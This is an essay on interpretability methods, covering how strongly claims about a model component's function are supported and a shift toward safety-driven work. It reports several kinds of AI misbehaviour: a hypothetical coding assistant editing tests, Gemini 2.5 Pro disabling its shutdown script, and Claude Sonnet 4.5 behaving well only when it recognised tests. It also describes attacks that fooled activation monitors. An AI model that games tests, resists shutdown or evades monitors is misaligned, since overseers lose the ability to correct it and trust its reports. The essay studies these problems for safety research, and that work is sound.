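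Even when researchers know each part's role, they may not know how the roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, an area on both sides of the brain that is active while a mouse waits to make a movement. The two sides might maintain this activity independently, redundantly, or only together. In a 2016 experiment, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. Either side seems able to preserve the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the restored activity came from.

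The last principle is to look for what stays the same as conditions change. Some studies have found that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant across training or model size while the components that carry it out change. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders may learn different individual features but similar larger subspaces. In such cases, a claim about a particular head or feature is likely to become outdated sooner than a claim about the algorithm or subspace, and researchers may have to reconsider what they chose to study.

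Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to cover every step or to take the steps in a fixed order. They also separate claims about a model from claims about the world. If researchers find a mechanism in a model trained on scientific data, they have only a hypothesis about the phenomenon the data describe, and need independent evidence to test it.

The principles help a reader see which step a study has skipped. They don't address what a component is for, and they don't settle how many rival explanations a researcher must rule out before assigning it a role, which is often the hardest judgement to make.

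### One sentence at four strengths

With claims about purpose added, the steps give four strengths of claim about a component.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from new examples, much better than the same kind of probe does in networks with random weights | Whether the model uses the information |
| The component is causally relevant | Changing the component changes the behaviour, and comparable changes elsewhere don't | What the component does |
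| The component plays this role | Interventions for which rival accounts of the role predict different results | What it does in other behaviours and on untested inputs |
| The component is for this | Training experiments showing that this effect is why the component formed or persisted; or, for a deployment function, evidence of what people use the system for and how the component contributes | Whether it still performs the function, and how well |

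The claims get more ambitious down the table, but a claim doesn't always imply the ones above it. A component can be for something it no longer does, as a heart in cardiac arrest is still for pumping blood. A component can also be causally relevant without carrying the information in question, as the brain region Nif is for a finch's song. An ablation can fail to reveal a relevant component if the rest of the model compensates for its loss (self-repair).

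Suppose a coding assistant sometimes cheats by editing the tests that its code has to pass. Researchers find a direction in its activations that is strong when this happens, and announce: "We have found the model's cheating detector." The word "detector" suggests a purpose, but a reader can't tell what they have shown. With invented results, they could write one of these instead:

- Information present: "A probe on this direction told cheating from honest runs with 94% accuracy on new transcripts. Probes on randomly initialised copies averaged 58%."
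- Causally relevant: "When we removed this direction, the assistant admitted its edits in 10% of cheating runs instead of 60%. Removing random directions made no difference."
- Plays this role: "This direction carries information about edited tests to the layers that write the assistant's final report. When we added it to honest runs, the assistant reported edits that it hadn't made, but its code stayed the same."
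- Is for this: "Training strengthened this direction because it made the assistant's reports accurate. When we repeated the training without rewarding accurate reports, the direction didn't form."

The role claim could still be wrong, because the direction might make the assistant confess to anything. If so, adding the direction to a run about managing files might produce a false confession to deleting a file. Researchers who had tested only confessions about edited tests couldn't tell which explanation was right. The claim about purpose has a similar weakness, because the second training run may have changed much more than the reward for accurate reports.

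### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Some researchers now spend less effort on working out exactly what components do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with a "proxy task", a test on today's models that gives objective feedback. It also advises them to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

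One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. The team measured progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. The scores improved, but Nanda and colleagues found it hard to say what the improvement meant. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. They had expected probes built on the autoencoders' directions to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

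In another project, the team investigated why the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They explained the behaviour without assigning a function to any component.

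Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It also investigates misbehaviour, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Jack Lindsey and Neel Nanda had both co-authored *Open Problems* less than two years earlier.

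Judging interpretability work by a safety task avoids much of the dispute over function. A team that does this doesn't have to find the correct way to divide a network, choose between algorithms that predict the same results, or decide whether training is a kind of selection. The team may also have less use for the best-studied examples. Nanda and colleagues hold projects on very small models, such as GPT-2 small, to a higher standard because findings about them may not carry over to the most advanced models.

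One reader of the statement objected on the Alignment Forum that the most important discoveries can rarely be justified in advance by their uses, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and want part of the field to keep doing such work. But they think researchers enjoy this work and so already do more of it than its value warrants. They don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time.

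Nanda and colleagues still seek understanding. They allow that a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about how a model works. Hu and colleagues also ask for such a prediction before anyone assigns a causal role. The main difference is that Nanda and colleagues want a reason to think the hypothesis matters.

### What a steering experiment or a monitor assumes

Nanda and colleagues' leading example of useful interpretability still depends on a functional claim. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

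The natural interpretation is that the model recognised the tests less easily and so behaved more as it would in ordinary use. Another possibility is that the direction also supports good behaviour, so subtracting it made the model behave worse everywhere. In that case, the 8% would overstate how often the model misbehaves outside tests. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could subtract the direction in conversations the model already treats as real. The model's behaviour should change little if the direction only signals a test, but should get worse if the direction also supports good behaviour.

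Monitoring a model requires only a weaker claim. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect this signal as a model runs. To say that the signal accompanies reward hacking is to claim only that the information is present. The title is a stronger claim, because "know" suggests that the model can make some use of the information.

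For monitoring, it may not matter whether the model uses the signal. Like heart sounds, the signal can be useful even if it is only a by-product, so engineers don't need to know whether it has a function. But they do have to assume that it will be strong when the model cheats in ways nobody has recorded and weak when the model is honest, and that further training won't change this. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

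People can also attack the signal deliberately. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. With these inputs, the monitors missed almost all of the harmful text. In one experiment, the researchers kept retraining the monitor on earlier attacks, but new attacks got past it more than 70 times.

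Engineers can build a monitor without making a claim about the signal's causal role, but knowing that role would help them judge this risk and give them much better grounds for relying on the monitor. If the signal is a by-product, the model could lose it and go on cheating. If the model needs the signal to cheat, losing it should also stop the cheating, unless the model has another way to do the same thing.

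Tools that turn activations into sentences rest on a similar assumption. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, it gave evidence that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also outperformed agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but they could still be wrong about what the activations do.

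### Have the position papers changed practice?

There is little evidence that these papers have changed how researchers work. They cite one another. For example, Hu and colleagues refer to Vilas and colleagues and to *Open Problems*, and Williams and colleagues draw on Kästner and Crook. But this shows only that people who write about standards read each other's work. Hu and colleagues' principles are too new to have had much effect. Better evidence would be a benchmark that scores claims about causal relevance and causal role separately, or a conference that asks reviewers to check which of the two a paper has supported.

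The two laboratories have changed their practice, but mostly for other reasons. Nanda and colleagues thank academics and safety researchers for influencing them, but they argue mainly from what had worked and what hadn't. Lindsey cites models whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to, and incidents that the company had to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use independent methods, as Kästner and Crook advise, but could easily have done so without reading that advice.

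In neuroscience, demonstrations of failure seem to have had more effect than general advice. Méloux and colleagues credit the dead-salmon experiment with contributing to a wider reckoning over statistics, and they describe an influential study in which research groups got different results from the same data and question. Interpretability researchers could run a similar study by giving several teams the same network and behaviour and comparing the functions they assign to its heads.
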